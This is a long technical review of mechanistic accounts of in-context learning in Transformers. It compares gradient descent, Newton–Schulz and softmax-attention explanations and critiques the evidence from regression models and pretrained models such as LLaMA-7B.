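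Suppose a fixed-scale layer with η = 1/3 is scaled for a largest singular value of 1 and receives a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 2. The layer computes 2 − 2³/3 = −0.67, while EAGLE, which measures the norm first, gets 1.33. The minus sign alone is harmless because B changes sign too. But with γ = 1, the fixed-scale layer also writes four times the correct answer into D and multiplies C by −3. The second layer corrects these errors exactly, because 0.67 happens to be the size it is scaled for. With a singular value of 3, however, the first layer produces −6 and the second 156. The computation recovers when the singular value is below √5, or about 2.24, times the size the first layer is scaled for, and blows up above that.

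This probably explains why the loss occasionally spiked during training. Lutz and colleagues attribute the spikes to prompts in which ‖A‖ was unusually large, so that the learned solver failed to converge. EAGLE does not have this problem. Multiplying the whole prompt by 10 correctly makes EAGLE's answer 10 times as large, but would make a network trained on the original scale diverge.

*Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026) draws the same distinction for a closely related iteration in optimisers. The classical version first divides the matrix by a number computed from it, so that no singular value exceeds 1. A version with a fixed scale has a stable region, and the paper's guarantee applies only to matrices whose singular values lie inside that region.

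The constants also differ. The theorem uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, while the network uses about 1 and 1.9. The trained constants work only with the trained scale, so we can't put them into the published rule. If η = 1 and ρ comes from the matrix's own norm, the first line sets the largest singular value to exactly zero. By then D has received 1.9 times the correct answer in that direction, and no later layer can correct it because A is zero there. With the trained scale, a matrix whose norm is 58% of the batch maximum has effective constants of 0.33 and 0.63, which are close to the theorem's η and somewhat below its γ.

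A larger η may also be better for the network. For singular values of 0.8 and 0.1 on the batch scale, one step with η = 1 reduces their ratio from 8 to 2.9, while one step of EAGLE with the theorem's constants reduces it only to 5.4. The larger constant loses the guarantee of convergence but gives a faster start, which is a sensible trade for a network with four layers. The developers of the Muon optimiser made a similar choice. *The Polar Express* (2025) recounts that Muon first used an iteration of this kind, which is slow to start, and then switched to a scheme by Jordan. Jordan's scheme never converges fully, but its error levels off at about 0.3, which is accurate enough for an optimiser.

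Lutz and colleagues checked their simplifications mainly on data like the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show why that may not be enough. They trained small softmax Transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They built simplified copies, for example by projecting the keys and queries of the second layer onto a few main directions. With four directions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the copy often disagreed with it, so a researcher judging by the copy would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

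A simplified copy can also do better than the network it describes. When Friedman and colleagues let the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring token, the copy was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the network. EAGLE differs from its network in the same way, because the rescaling is an idealisation that makes the rule work on prompts where the network breaks down.

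Friedman and colleagues also trained models on Java code. Simplified copies of these models were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, particularly when the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier. This gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java, so new data doesn't always expose a simplification's flaws. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time. Lutz and colleagues simplify every layer, which gives errors more chances to build up, but their layers are much simpler, and the fixed scale is visible in the formula.

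### Gradient descent or Newton–Schulz?

Researchers can agree on the formula and still disagree about what to call it. Von Oswald and colleagues presented GD++ as improved gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues regard EAGLE as the same update but reject that reading for two reasons. First, gradient descent adjusts a parameter, and nothing in the network's training refers to one. Second, they consider the conditioning central to the method, and the conditioning is a known procedure, the Newton–Schulz iteration.

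The second claim is easy to verify. For η = 1/3 and a matrix of norm 1, the first line of EAGLE followed by rescaling gives

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

which is a Newton–Schulz iteration. There are two iterations by this name, though. One computes inverses. To find 1/a for a number a, it repeats y ← y(2 − ay), so for a = 2 and a start of 0.4 it gives 0.48 and then 0.4992. The iteration in EAGLE instead pushes every nonzero singular value towards 1 and leaves the directions alone, which is how *The Polar Express* describes it. EAGLE never computes an inverse explicitly. It transforms A until no inverse is needed, because once all the singular values are 1, BAᵀC is already the answer. Lutz and colleagues call this "implicit matrix inversion", which seems fair.

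Von Oswald and colleagues had also noted that the factor I − γXXᵀ in GD++ resembles the start of a Neumann series, which builds an inverse from powers of a matrix. For a number m between 0 and 2, the series is 1/m = 1 + (1 − m) + (1 − m)² + …, and its first two terms sum to 2 − m.

The objection that there is no parameter is weaker, and an appendix by Lutz and colleagues supplies the best argument against it. There they trained another network to output W itself, after adding a trainable bias to its queries. The rule they extracted changes A and B as before and updates W by

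W ← W − γρ(WA − B)Aᵀ

This is a gradient step on the squared error ½‖WA − B‖². They also state that WC equals EAGLE's D at every layer. So EAGLE makes the same predictions as gradient descent on a series of losses that have the same minimizer, each with more even curvature than the last.

EAGLE and GD++ are also slightly different updates. Both use the same four matrix products, but GD++ has one constant for the inputs (A and C) and another for the answers (B and D), while EAGLE has one for the examples (A and B) and another for the queries (the new inputs C and their answers D). They differ because the value-projection matrix can only treat entries differently within a token. Each GD++ token is an example, so its entries are inputs and an answer, whereas each EAGLE token is a variable, with entries for the examples and queries.

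In a small case, there is one example with input 1 and answer 3, the query is 2, the constants are 1/3 and 1/2, and ρ stays at 1. After one layer of EAGLE, the example is (0.67, 2), the query is 1, and the prediction is 3. After one layer of GD++, the example is (0.67, 1.5), the query is 1.33, and the prediction is also 3. Both predict 3.67 after the second layer and agree after every later one. This also holds for matrices, because the factors that the two rules apply to B and C can be swapped without changing the product BAᵀC. EAGLE preserves the relation between input and answer while progressively shrinking the query, whereas GD++ shrinks the query less and turns the answers into errors that still need correcting. Comparing predictions, even after each layer, could not distinguish the two rules, but inspecting B or C would.

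So the names stand for partly different computations, and one could tell from the states which one a network performs. By that standard, EAGLE is the right formula for the networks of Lutz and colleagues, and GD++ for the looped models of von Oswald and colleagues. The states can't settle whether either is "really" gradient descent, because the rewriting in terms of W is exact. The name still affects what people expect. Someone who hears "gradient descent" will expect the number of steps to grow with the square of the condition number, which is far too pessimistic for the extracted rule. If the rule is called "Newton–Schulz" instead, they will expect the matrix to be rescaled first, and may not think to test the network on a prompt three times as large as usual.

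## What changes when softmax and other parts are put back

The networks reverse-engineered so far have no softmax or feedforward layers, and most receive each input and its answer in the same token. Researchers can see which findings depend on these simplifications by undoing them one at a time while keeping the synthetic task.

### Softmax and token format in the first experiments

Von Oswald and colleagues began testing softmax attention in the same paper as their linear experiments. They trained one softmax layer with one head on their regression task, and it could not match the loss of a single gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights they tried. The weight vectors it computed from the prompt also agreed much less closely with those of gradient descent than the linear layer's did. Adding a second head closed most of the gap in loss and improved the agreement, but the linear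 layer was still better on both.

The token format matters too. The gradient construction needs x and y in the same token, but in language a question and its answer occupy different positions. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore gave a two-layer model inputs and their answers in alternating tokens. The model reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive only to the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies neighbouring tokens together and the second takes the gradient step.

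Von Oswald and colleagues could train this model only with softmax in the first layer, although linear attention can also copy. Suppose every position carries its own unit vector, and each input token's query is the unit vector of the next position. Its score is then 1 with the next token and 0 with all the others, so a linear layer copies the next token exactly. With 21 tokens, softmax turns these same scores into a weight of only 12% on the next token, and the score has to rise to about 10 before the weight reaches 99.9%. The linear layer can therefore represent the copying step, but training failed to find it. Von Oswald and colleagues call the finding preliminary, but it fits other evidence that softmax layers learn to copy easily, as in the induction heads of language models.

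Softmax thus seems to hinder the gradient step and help with copying. A gradient step needs weights that vary in proportion to the scores, which softmax provides only when all the scores are small, whereas copying needs one score far above the rest.

### How two softmax heads imitate a linear one

Suppose a query has small scores s₁, …, s_N with the N examples. The exponential of a small score s is about 1 + s, so the exponentials add up to about N(1 + s̄), where s̄ is the mean score. Dividing by this sum gives

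weight of example i ≈ (1/N)(1 + sᵢ − s̄)

The head multiplies each answer yᵢ by its weight and sums the results. The 1 contributes the unweighted average of the answers, which does not depend on the query. The term sᵢ contributes what linear attention would compute, and −s̄ corrects it.

Now add a second head whose scores have the opposite signs, and subtract its output from that of the first. The average cancels, leaving

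(2/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) yᵢ

The terms with squared scores cancel as well, so the relative error of this formula shrinks with the square of the scores. For the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the new input 1, with each score equal to γ times the product of the inputs, the formula gives 1.333 after division by 2γ. The actual softmax pair, divided the same way, gives 1.150 for γ = 1, which is 14% lower, and 1.331 for γ = 0.1.

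The pair differs from a linear head only in that it subtracts the mean score, which amounts to subtracting the mean input from every example input. In the same example, a linear head would average the products xy and get 9.33. The pair instead computes the covariance of x and y, which stays the same if you add 100 to every answer. The difference disappears when the inputs average zero and the prompts are long.

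Von Oswald and colleagues derived this cancellation and found signs of it in their trained two-head layer. After each head's key-query matrix was scaled by that head's output weight, the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices were almost exactly opposite, so the sum of the scaled matrices was close to the diagonal matrix of the gradient construction.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied the pattern more thoroughly. They trained one-layer softmax models from ordinary random starting weights on prompts with five input variables, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1. In each head, the relevant part of the key-query matrix became a multiple ω of the identity, and the value side kept only y, multiplied by a number μ. Two-head models learned ω = 0.13 and μ = 3.5 in one head, and ω = −0.13 and μ = −3.5 in the other. In a four-head model, one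 head was positive, two negative heads together filled the role of the single negative head, and the fourth had weights near zero. The four-head model made nearly the same predictions as the two-head model.

A single head has to compromise. To get the right scale for the answer, the product μω must be close to 1. Small scores therefore require a large μ, which also magnifies the unwanted average of the answers. He and colleagues approximate the error of one head, leaving out the irreducible noise, as

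(1 − μω)² + ((1 + σ²)/N) μ² e^(dω²)

where d is the number of input variables and σ² the noise variance. For a fixed product μω, the second term is smallest at ω = 1/√d, or 0.45 here, and the trained head had 0.52. For a pair of opposite heads, the corresponding term keeps falling as ω shrinks, and its limit is smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. With the numbers from this experiment, the formula puts the lowest error at about 27% of the signal's variance for one head and 12% for a pair. This explains why the second head helped so much and why a third adds nothing.

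It also makes weights harder to compare. The approximate loss of a pair approaches its minimum as ω goes to zero and μ goes to infinity, so no finite weights are optimal. The loss is nearly flat in that direction, so training moves the weights slowly, and their final values depend on the learning rate and the number of steps. Researchers can compare only the product 2μω, which is the size of the gradient step. It was 0.887 in the trained model, close to the predicted 0.879.

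The exponential matters little here. He et al. replaced it with 1 + tanh(x) and with linear and squared functions, each still divided by its sum over the examples. The heads again formed opposite pairs, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. When the input variables were correlated, the pair learned a full matrix instead of ω times the identity and took a preconditioned step.

When each example had several answers, however, individual heads sometimes worked on more than one at once. This happened when there were more answers than heads, but fewer than twice as many. Assigning one function to each head would misdescribe such a model.

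### Prompts longer than those in training

He et al. also report that softmax models generalize better to longer prompts. They trained the models on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling as the prompts grew, while the linear models' error began to rise beyond 40 examples.

This result depends on the linear model keeping the divisor of 40 from training. On 80 examples, it sums twice as many terms but still divides by 40, so its answers are about twice as large. The layers that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed divide by the actual number of examples and improve with longer prompts. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, prove the same for linear attention on a classification task and attribute it to the division by prompt length. The advantage that He and colleagues found therefore comes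 from normalisation, which softmax does automatically and a linear layer can do with a count of the examples.

Softmax does not remove the other problem with longer prompts, which is that the trained pair still has the step size that suited 40 examples. On a prompt with a million examples, its prediction would be about 89% of the correct value. The linear layer of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett falls short for the same reason.

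### The large-prompt limit

Softmax attention behaves like linear attention in two cases, when the scores are small and when the prompts are long and Gaussian. The second case, mentioned earlier, holds for scores of any size.

Suppose the tokens come from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, and a token z' gets the score uᵀz', where u depends on the query. Softmax weights each token by the exponential of its score. Multiplying the Gaussian density by e^(uᵀz') and rescaling gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean m + Γu. On an infinitely long prompt, the softmax average is this new mean, which is linear in u. If m is zero, the head computes exactly what normalised linear attention would, without a second head.

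*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* extends this from fixed weights to training. For any tolerance ε, once prompts are long enough, the trained softmax layer's final loss is at most ε above that of the infinite-prompt model. The theorem assumes gradient flow on the exact average loss, tokens without heavy tails, and an infinite-prompt model whose weights stay bounded during training. For linear regression, the final loss comes within ε of zero if, in addition, the inputs are Gaussian with an invertible covariance, the answers are noise-free, and training starts from the small, specially structured weights of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. The theorem gives no formula for the required prompt length, and it does not guarantee that the weights converge at a fixed length.

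That prompt length can be large when the scores are large. For standard Gaussian inputs x in one dimension and the score 3x, the infinite-prompt average is 3, but only about one example in 740 exceeds 3. A softmax average cannot exceed the largest value it averages, so on a prompt of 100 examples it will usually be below 3. The paper's bounds reflect this, since the error falls as a power of the prompt length, with an exponent that depends on the weights.

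Linearity depends on the Gaussian assumption. If every input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the softmax average for the score ux tends to tanh(u) as the prompt grows. For u = 3, this limit is 0.995, whereas Gaussian inputs would give 3. The comparison between finite and infinite prompts also covers such inputs, but the infinite-prompt model is no longer linear.

In the paper's experiments, which used five input variables and noisy answers, the longer the prompts were, the closer the weights of softmax and linear attention stayed during training. Linear attention had the lower error throughout, but the margin shrank as prompts grew longer. The setup differed from that of He and colleagues, whose findings this seems to contradict. Here the linear model was normalised, each model was tested at the prompt length it had trained on, and the softmax model had a single head, for which the penalty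 shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Finding one relevant token

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which only one token carries information about the answer, whereas in regression every example does. The tokens are random vectors. A hidden direction k* determines which token matters, and the answer is that token's component along another hidden direction, v*. Both directions are the same for all prompts, so the network can store them in its weights, but the relevant token's position changes, so the network has to find it in each prompt. In one version of the task, the relevant token is shifted along k*, and in another, a token is more likely to be relevant if its component along k* is larger.

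Duranthon and colleagues prove that one softmax layer achieves the lowest possible error in both versions, given unlimited training data. Given the prompt, the probability that token i is the relevant one is proportional to e^(cχᵢ), where χᵢ is the component of token i along k* and c is a constant. The best prediction is the average of the candidate answers weighted by these probabilities, which is the formula for softmax attention.

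Linear attention falls short because it can't suppress irrelevant tokens. In the extreme case, the relevant token is always the one with the largest χ. With large enough scores, softmax puts almost all its weight on that token, so its error can be arbitrarily close to zero. A linear layer must use weights of the form a + bχᵢ. Even when both hidden directions are known, the best a and b leave 34% of the answer's variance unexplained for two tokens, 66% for ten and 93% for a hundred.

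The exponential matters on this task, unlike in regression. Duranthon and colleagues compared softmax with other normalised functions and with functions applied to each score separately, and they attribute its advantage to both the exponential and the normalisation. The proof that softmax is optimal requires the odds between two tokens to be exponential in the difference of their scores. In the version with a shifted token, this condition follows from the Gaussian distribution of the tokens and doesn't have to be chosen to suit softmax. With limited training data, softmax is no longer optimal but still beats linear attention.

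A linear layer is therefore a poor model of how Transformers look things up in a long text. The small-score analysis doesn't apply there either, because a head needs large differences between scores to pick out one token among many.

### Classification

When the answers are class labels instead of numbers, softmax attention no longer matches linear attention, even with Gaussian inputs and infinitely long prompts. Suppose x is standard Gaussian and the label is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With the score ux, the softmax average of the labels tends to 0.84 for u = 1 and 0.98 for u = 2, and it never exceeds 1. The linear sum grows in proportion to u.

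Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, asked what algorithm a softmax layer learns in this setting. For each prompt, they drew five random class vectors on the unit sphere and 100 example points, 20 per class, and labelled each point by its nearest class vector. The model saw the points and labels but not the class vectors, and had to classify a new point. It used a separate softmax to turn the layer's output into class probabilities, which a linear-attention model also needs for this task.

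For linear attention, the gradient account carries over. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, starting from equal probabilities for all classes, scores each class by

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx_query)

where yᵢ is now 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the others. The trained linear layer agreed closely with this step in its predictions and their sensitivity to the query.

For softmax attention, Dragutinović and colleagues replace the dot product with the kernel exp(−‖xᵢ − x_query‖²/2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the inputs grows. Gradient descent with this kernel fits a linear model to an expanded set of features, so it can draw curved boundaries. On the unit sphere, the squared distance is 2 − 2xᵢᵀx_query, so the kernel is proportional to exp(xᵢᵀx_query/σ²), the numerator of a softmax weight. Dividing by the softmax denominator makes the step size depend on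 the prompt and the query, with smaller steps when many examples lie near the query. The trained layer closely matched this procedure after a search for the best kernel width σ and overall scale.

Suppose one query has one nearby example and another has ten, all of the same class. If each nearby example has a kernel value of 0.9 and all others are close to zero, a fixed step size gives the correct class a score ten times as high for the second query. Softmax gives both queries the same score, because its denominator divides by the sum of the kernel values, so all of the weight goes to that class in either case.

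In the ablations, a layer with a fixed step size and the best kernel width had essentially the same accuracy as the full softmax layer, but a higher loss. This is because the adaptive step divides all class scores by the same positive number, which changes how confident the prediction is but not which class scores highest. A softmax layer with its width fixed at σ² = 1 gained little from the adaptive step. The learned width therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy over linear attention.

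"Gradient descent" is a looser description here than in regression, because a gradient step produces one function that applies to every query, whereas this procedure chooses a new step size for each query. A weighted vote among nearby examples is a more natural description of the layer. Some trained models instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their classes, a strategy that Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. It resembles the negative head in regression, but without the paired positive head.

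Rysmakhanov and colleagues' study of linear attention seems more favourable to the linear model. They also use a softmax readout, but with two classes, Gaussian inputs, and random labels whose probabilities depend on wᵀx. The unregularised linear layer's output approaches that of the best possible classifier as prompts grow longer and training prompts more numerous.

The geometry of the classes can explain the difference. One gradient step from zero scores each class by the average of its examples. With two classes and Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, this average correctly points along w. With several unevenly spaced classes, the averages point in the wrong directions. For example, if three class vectors lie on a circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, the border between the first two should be at 30°, but a rule based on class averages puts it at about 21°, however many examples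 there are. A linear classifier could get every label right by using the class vectors themselves, so the limitation comes from taking a single step, not from the linear boundary.

The theory of Rysmakhanov and colleagues also shows how far the layer is from the ideal before that limit. The layer's output is a multiple of the true signal plus two kinds of noise. One comes from the prompt's examples and shrinks as the test prompt gets longer. The other comes from learning the weights from a finite training set and remains however long the test prompt is. If the multiple is wrong, the model can pick the right class but report the wrong probability.

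Classification also needs more training data than regression. Lu and colleagues found that the regression error peaks when the number of training prompts is about d². In classification without regularisation, the best weights are infinite until there are more than about 2d² prompts. Below this threshold, the layer can separate all the training answers perfectly, so larger weights always reduce the loss. The threshold rises when the labels are less random or the prompts are longer. Experiments with softmax attention showed qualitatively similar behaviour, which is weaker support than the close numerical agreement for trained linear models.

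### Layer normalisation and feedforward layers

When von Oswald and colleagues placed layer normalisation before a linear attention layer, the loss rose above that of a gradient step and the agreement with gradient descent fell. A two-layer model with normalisation only between the layers had the same problem, and extra heads didn't help much.

Layer normalisation loses information because it subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With two-entry tokens (x, y), it turns (1, 2), (10, 20) and (1, 3) all into (−1, 1), so the slope is lost before attention is applied. Longer tokens lose less information, but they still lose their scale. Losing scale had one benefit, since the normalised models did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training. The closed-form construction for simple regression also used this division.

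Feedforward layers fit the gradient account more easily. If one first transforms each input x into features m(x), a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on the errors Wm(x) − y, which lets the model fit nonlinear functions. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. They compared a network with one feedforward layer and one trained attention layer to one whose attention weights were fixed to perform the gradient step. Both reached about the same loss and learned similar functions.

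The comparison shows that training gains little by departing from the construction. It is weaker evidence on whether training would discover the same features independently, because the two feedforward layers started from identical random weights. A twelve-layer model with feedforward layers and four linear heads per layer also stayed close to GD++, but it had no layer normalisation.

### Full Transformers: Newton's method or no regression at all?

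Two studies of full softmax Transformers on linear regression reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the networks approximate Newton's method. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) concludes that models like GPT-2 don't run a regression algorithm.

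Newton's method here is the iteration for inverses from the previous section, which squares the relative error at every step. Gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by a fixed factor, so each additional Newton step doubles the total number of gradient steps needed to match it. Fu and colleagues trained a linear readout on each layer to see what the network would predict at that depth. In their networks, each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. The networks also handled badly conditioned data, on which gradient descent is slow.

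The trained Transformer and Newton's method match in their rate of progress, which is weaker than a match in the computation. Fu and colleagues prove that a Transformer can run Newton's method with about one layer per iteration. Each trained layer makes three times as much progress as a layer in that construction, so the trained layers can't be copies of it. The result also contrasts less with linear attention than the paper's title suggests, since EAGLE and GD++ have second-order convergence too.

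Naim and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models of various sizes on linear functions of one variable. The models predicted well within the training distribution but failed outside it. Because least squares would solve these prompts at any scale, Naim and colleagues reject the view that the models learned it or a similar algorithm.

Fu and colleagues mainly tracked how predictions improve from layer to layer on the kind of data the network was trained on, while Naim and colleagues tested whether the trained network works on other kinds of data. A network that approximates Newton's method only over the range of numbers in its training data could pass the first test and fail the second. The two studies also used different numbers of input variables. With one variable, a model can predict well by interpolating between slopes from training, but in 20 dimensions, where Garg and colleagues ruled out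 memorisation, there are too many directions to cover this way.

A model that fails outside the training range could still be using a version of Newton's method. The iteration has to start from a guess of suitable size, so if the weights fix the starting scale, it diverges on large inputs, as it does in the linear networks behind EAGLE. The GPT-2 models of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also did poorly on large inputs.

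Larger slopes are a better test than larger inputs. Gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and least squares all give predictions proportional to the answers in the prompt. Whatever a standard GPT-2 network has learned, its predictions can't stay proportional for arbitrarily large answers, because it applies layer normalisation to its last hidden state before the readout. This fixes the length of that state and so limits the size of every prediction. Failure on very large answers therefore reveals little about the algorithm, but failure on answers well below the limit would be evidence against all three methods.

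## Tests of the gradient-descent account in pretrained language models

Ordinary language models are pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to solve regression prompts. Their ability to use examples in a prompt appears as a by-product. Some researchers have proposed that these models, too, learn from their prompts by gradient descent.

### Two claims about gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two claims in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The first is that, for a given task, some set of Transformer weights makes learning from the prompt equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that any weights produced by ordinary pretraining have this property for any well-defined task.

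Handwritten constructions show that a Transformer's weights can implement gradient descent for linear regression, and von Oswald and colleagues found that training only on regression prompts produces such weights. But that training directly rewards learning from examples, and it lets the network specialize in a fixed format and a narrow family of tasks. Web pages and books have no such format, and predicting their next word rewards grammar and factual knowledge at least as much as learning from examples. The regression experiments are therefore evidence about what a Transformer can learn to do, but they don't establish what it learns to do in pretraining.

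Shen and colleagues concede that their claim about pretraining may be too strong, since a single model and task could refute it. A more plausible version is that some language models run something like gradient descent on some kinds of prompt. Failures on a few datasets are only weak evidence against that version.

"Gradient descent" also refers to two different computations. In the regression experiments, the gradient belongs to a small linear model whose weights are implicit in the activations, and it has a one-line formula. Others claim that examples in the prompt affect a language model in the same way as fine-tuning (further training the model's own weights) on those examples. The gradient for fine-tuning has to pass back through every layer. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call this claim the strong correspondence and point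 out that the regression papers never tested it.

### Attention as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue for the strong correspondence. They start from a linear layer with weights W₀ that trains by gradient descent. Each training example adds the outer product of an error signal eᵢ and the layer's input xᵢ to the weights, so the trained layer maps a new input q to

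(W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ) q = W₀q + Σ eᵢ(xᵢᵀq)

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues then reverse the argument, going from attention to a weight update. If we ignore the softmax, the examples in a prompt contribute Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) to an attention layer's output. This equals (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q, so the examples have the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to a weight matrix. They call these additions "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

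The backward step omits the condition that vᵢ, like eᵢ in gradient descent, must be the derivative of a loss. Instead, vᵢ can be any vector that the layer computes. A layer with random weights also adds Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, as does one that only copies words. The rewriting holds by algebra for every linear attention layer, so we can't use it to predict what a particular layer will do.

To derive a testable prediction from the meta-gradient description, one has to specify which loss the layer reduces. In the regression construction, each value is the error of the current guess. If the guess is already w = 2 and the examples follow y = 2x, all the values are zero and the layer does not change the model's prediction. A layer that used the answers y as its values would still change the prediction. An experiment can distinguish these layers, but the meta-gradient description fits both equally well.

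A linear attention layer and a gradient step for a linear model are both single matrix multiplications, but the layer's matrix depends on the examples in the prompt, and most settings of the layer's weights would produce a different matrix from the one in a gradient step. Some critics are therefore wrong to use similar algebra to dismiss the regression results on the grounds that the two were bound to match. The one-layer match is unsurprising for a different reason, which is the symmetry of the data in the theorem of Mahankali and colleagues.

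### Similarity scores and untrained networks

Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with actual fine-tuning in GPT models. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example in the order the examples appeared in the prompt. They concluded that the two procedures behave similarly. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a GPT-like model with 1.3 billion parameters and six text classification datasets, and found problems with the metrics and baselines.

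One metric compares how each attention layer's output at the last token changes when examples are added to the prompt with how it changes after fine-tuning on the same examples. The score is the cosine similarity of the two changes, averaged over layers. However, Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Scaling outputs to unit length before subtracting them can make unrelated changes look similar. Let z be the output without examples. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector r to z and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, where both are √3 times as long as z and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other. The new outputs are then twice as long as z, so after scaling, the two changes are (r − z)/(2‖z‖) and (r′ − z)/(2‖z‖). Their cosine similarity is 0.25 because both contain −z. When Deutch and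 colleagues left out the scaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other metric originally compared the attention scores themselves, before the softmax, so two procedures that hardly change the scores would look alike even if their changes pointed in different directions. Comparing only the changes lowered the average from 0.435 to 0.267.

Even these lower scores need a baseline. Dai and colleagues used random vectors, which scored close to zero. Deutch and colleagues ran both procedures on two untrained networks, which can't learn from a prompt. One had random weights throughout, and the other kept the trained embeddings and layer normalisation. The table averages their results over the five datasets for which they report these baselines.

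| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with trained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For the attention output, the trained network does no better than the random ones, so a similarity of 0.09 is not evidence of a learned algorithm. It may come from the architecture or from both procedures processing the same text.

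The trained network has a higher average attention score than the random networks, mostly because of SST5, a sentiment dataset on which it scored 0.31 and they scored 0.03 and 0.05. It also scored higher on two other datasets and slightly lower on the remaining two. The claim that untrained networks do at least as well therefore holds for the outputs but is too strong for the attention scores.

Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the strong correspondence. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, but when a model processes a prompt, the computation in each layer depends only on the layers before it.

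Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning that avoids the problem. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates that layer to improve that prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. The variant also makes larger updates, and they could not rule out that this caused the improvement. It doesn't closely approximate ordinary fine-tuning, since the cosine similarity between the two methods' updates was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

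All these scores measure whether prompting and fine-tuning make matching changes in every layer, so a model that ran gradient descent on a small internal problem in a few of its layers would score poorly too. The results therefore undermine the evidence for implicit fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about whether language models run the kind of gradient descent found in the regression models.

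### Order, outputs and weights in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They first tested whether the order of the examples in the prompt matters. Batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so if prompting were equivalent to it, reordering the examples could not change the model's answer.

They took eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, and put them in ten random orders. For every token in the vocabulary, they measured how much its predicted probability varied across the orders, then combined these variations into one number. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning used batch gradient descent, SGD or Adam. They found the same for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

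This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent in these models. Deutch and colleagues reply that one can also apply gradient descent to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, and then the order matters. The tests with SGD and Adam seem to answer this, but they ran for 200 passes over the examples, with measurements only every 20 passes, whereas a model reads its prompt once.

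Repeated passes over the examples can remove the order sensitivity that a single pass would have. For example, a linear rule with two input variables fits the input (1, 0) with answer 1 and the input (1, 1) with answer 0 when its weights are (1, −1). Starting from zero with step size 0.5, one pass in this order gives the weights (0.25, −0.25), and one pass in the reverse order gives (0.5, 0). For the new input (0, 2), these weights predict −0.5 and 0. After 20 passes, the predictions are −1.994 and −1.992, both close to the correct −2.

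Causal masking, which stops each token from using later ones, also creates order effects, as in the sequence models of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues. A deep stack of gradient steps with this mask would also fail the order test, unless the network corrected for the mask.

Next, Shen and colleagues compared the predictions of prompted and fine-tuned models, using one to eight examples from each of four datasets and trying four learning rates. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable tokens two models share. Prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models changed little between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

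Shen and colleagues also report little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned checkpoints with different learning rates or numbers of passes, apart from the earliest ones. By this measure, gradient descent with one setting would not be equivalent to gradient descent with another, so low overlap alone can't show that prompting works by a different mechanism. However, none of the settings they tried reproduced the effect of the prompt. With a single example, some version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of prompting on each dataset, but the version varied between datasets.

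To test for gradient descent on a small model inside the network, Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, either near the middle or among the last four, and the gap remained. They chose the value matrix because the regression construction keeps its initial guess there. But the construction changes only the activations, not the value matrix. Training that matrix on the language-modelling loss is a different computation, so this test provides little evidence about the construction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the subsets of weights that might serve as the small model.

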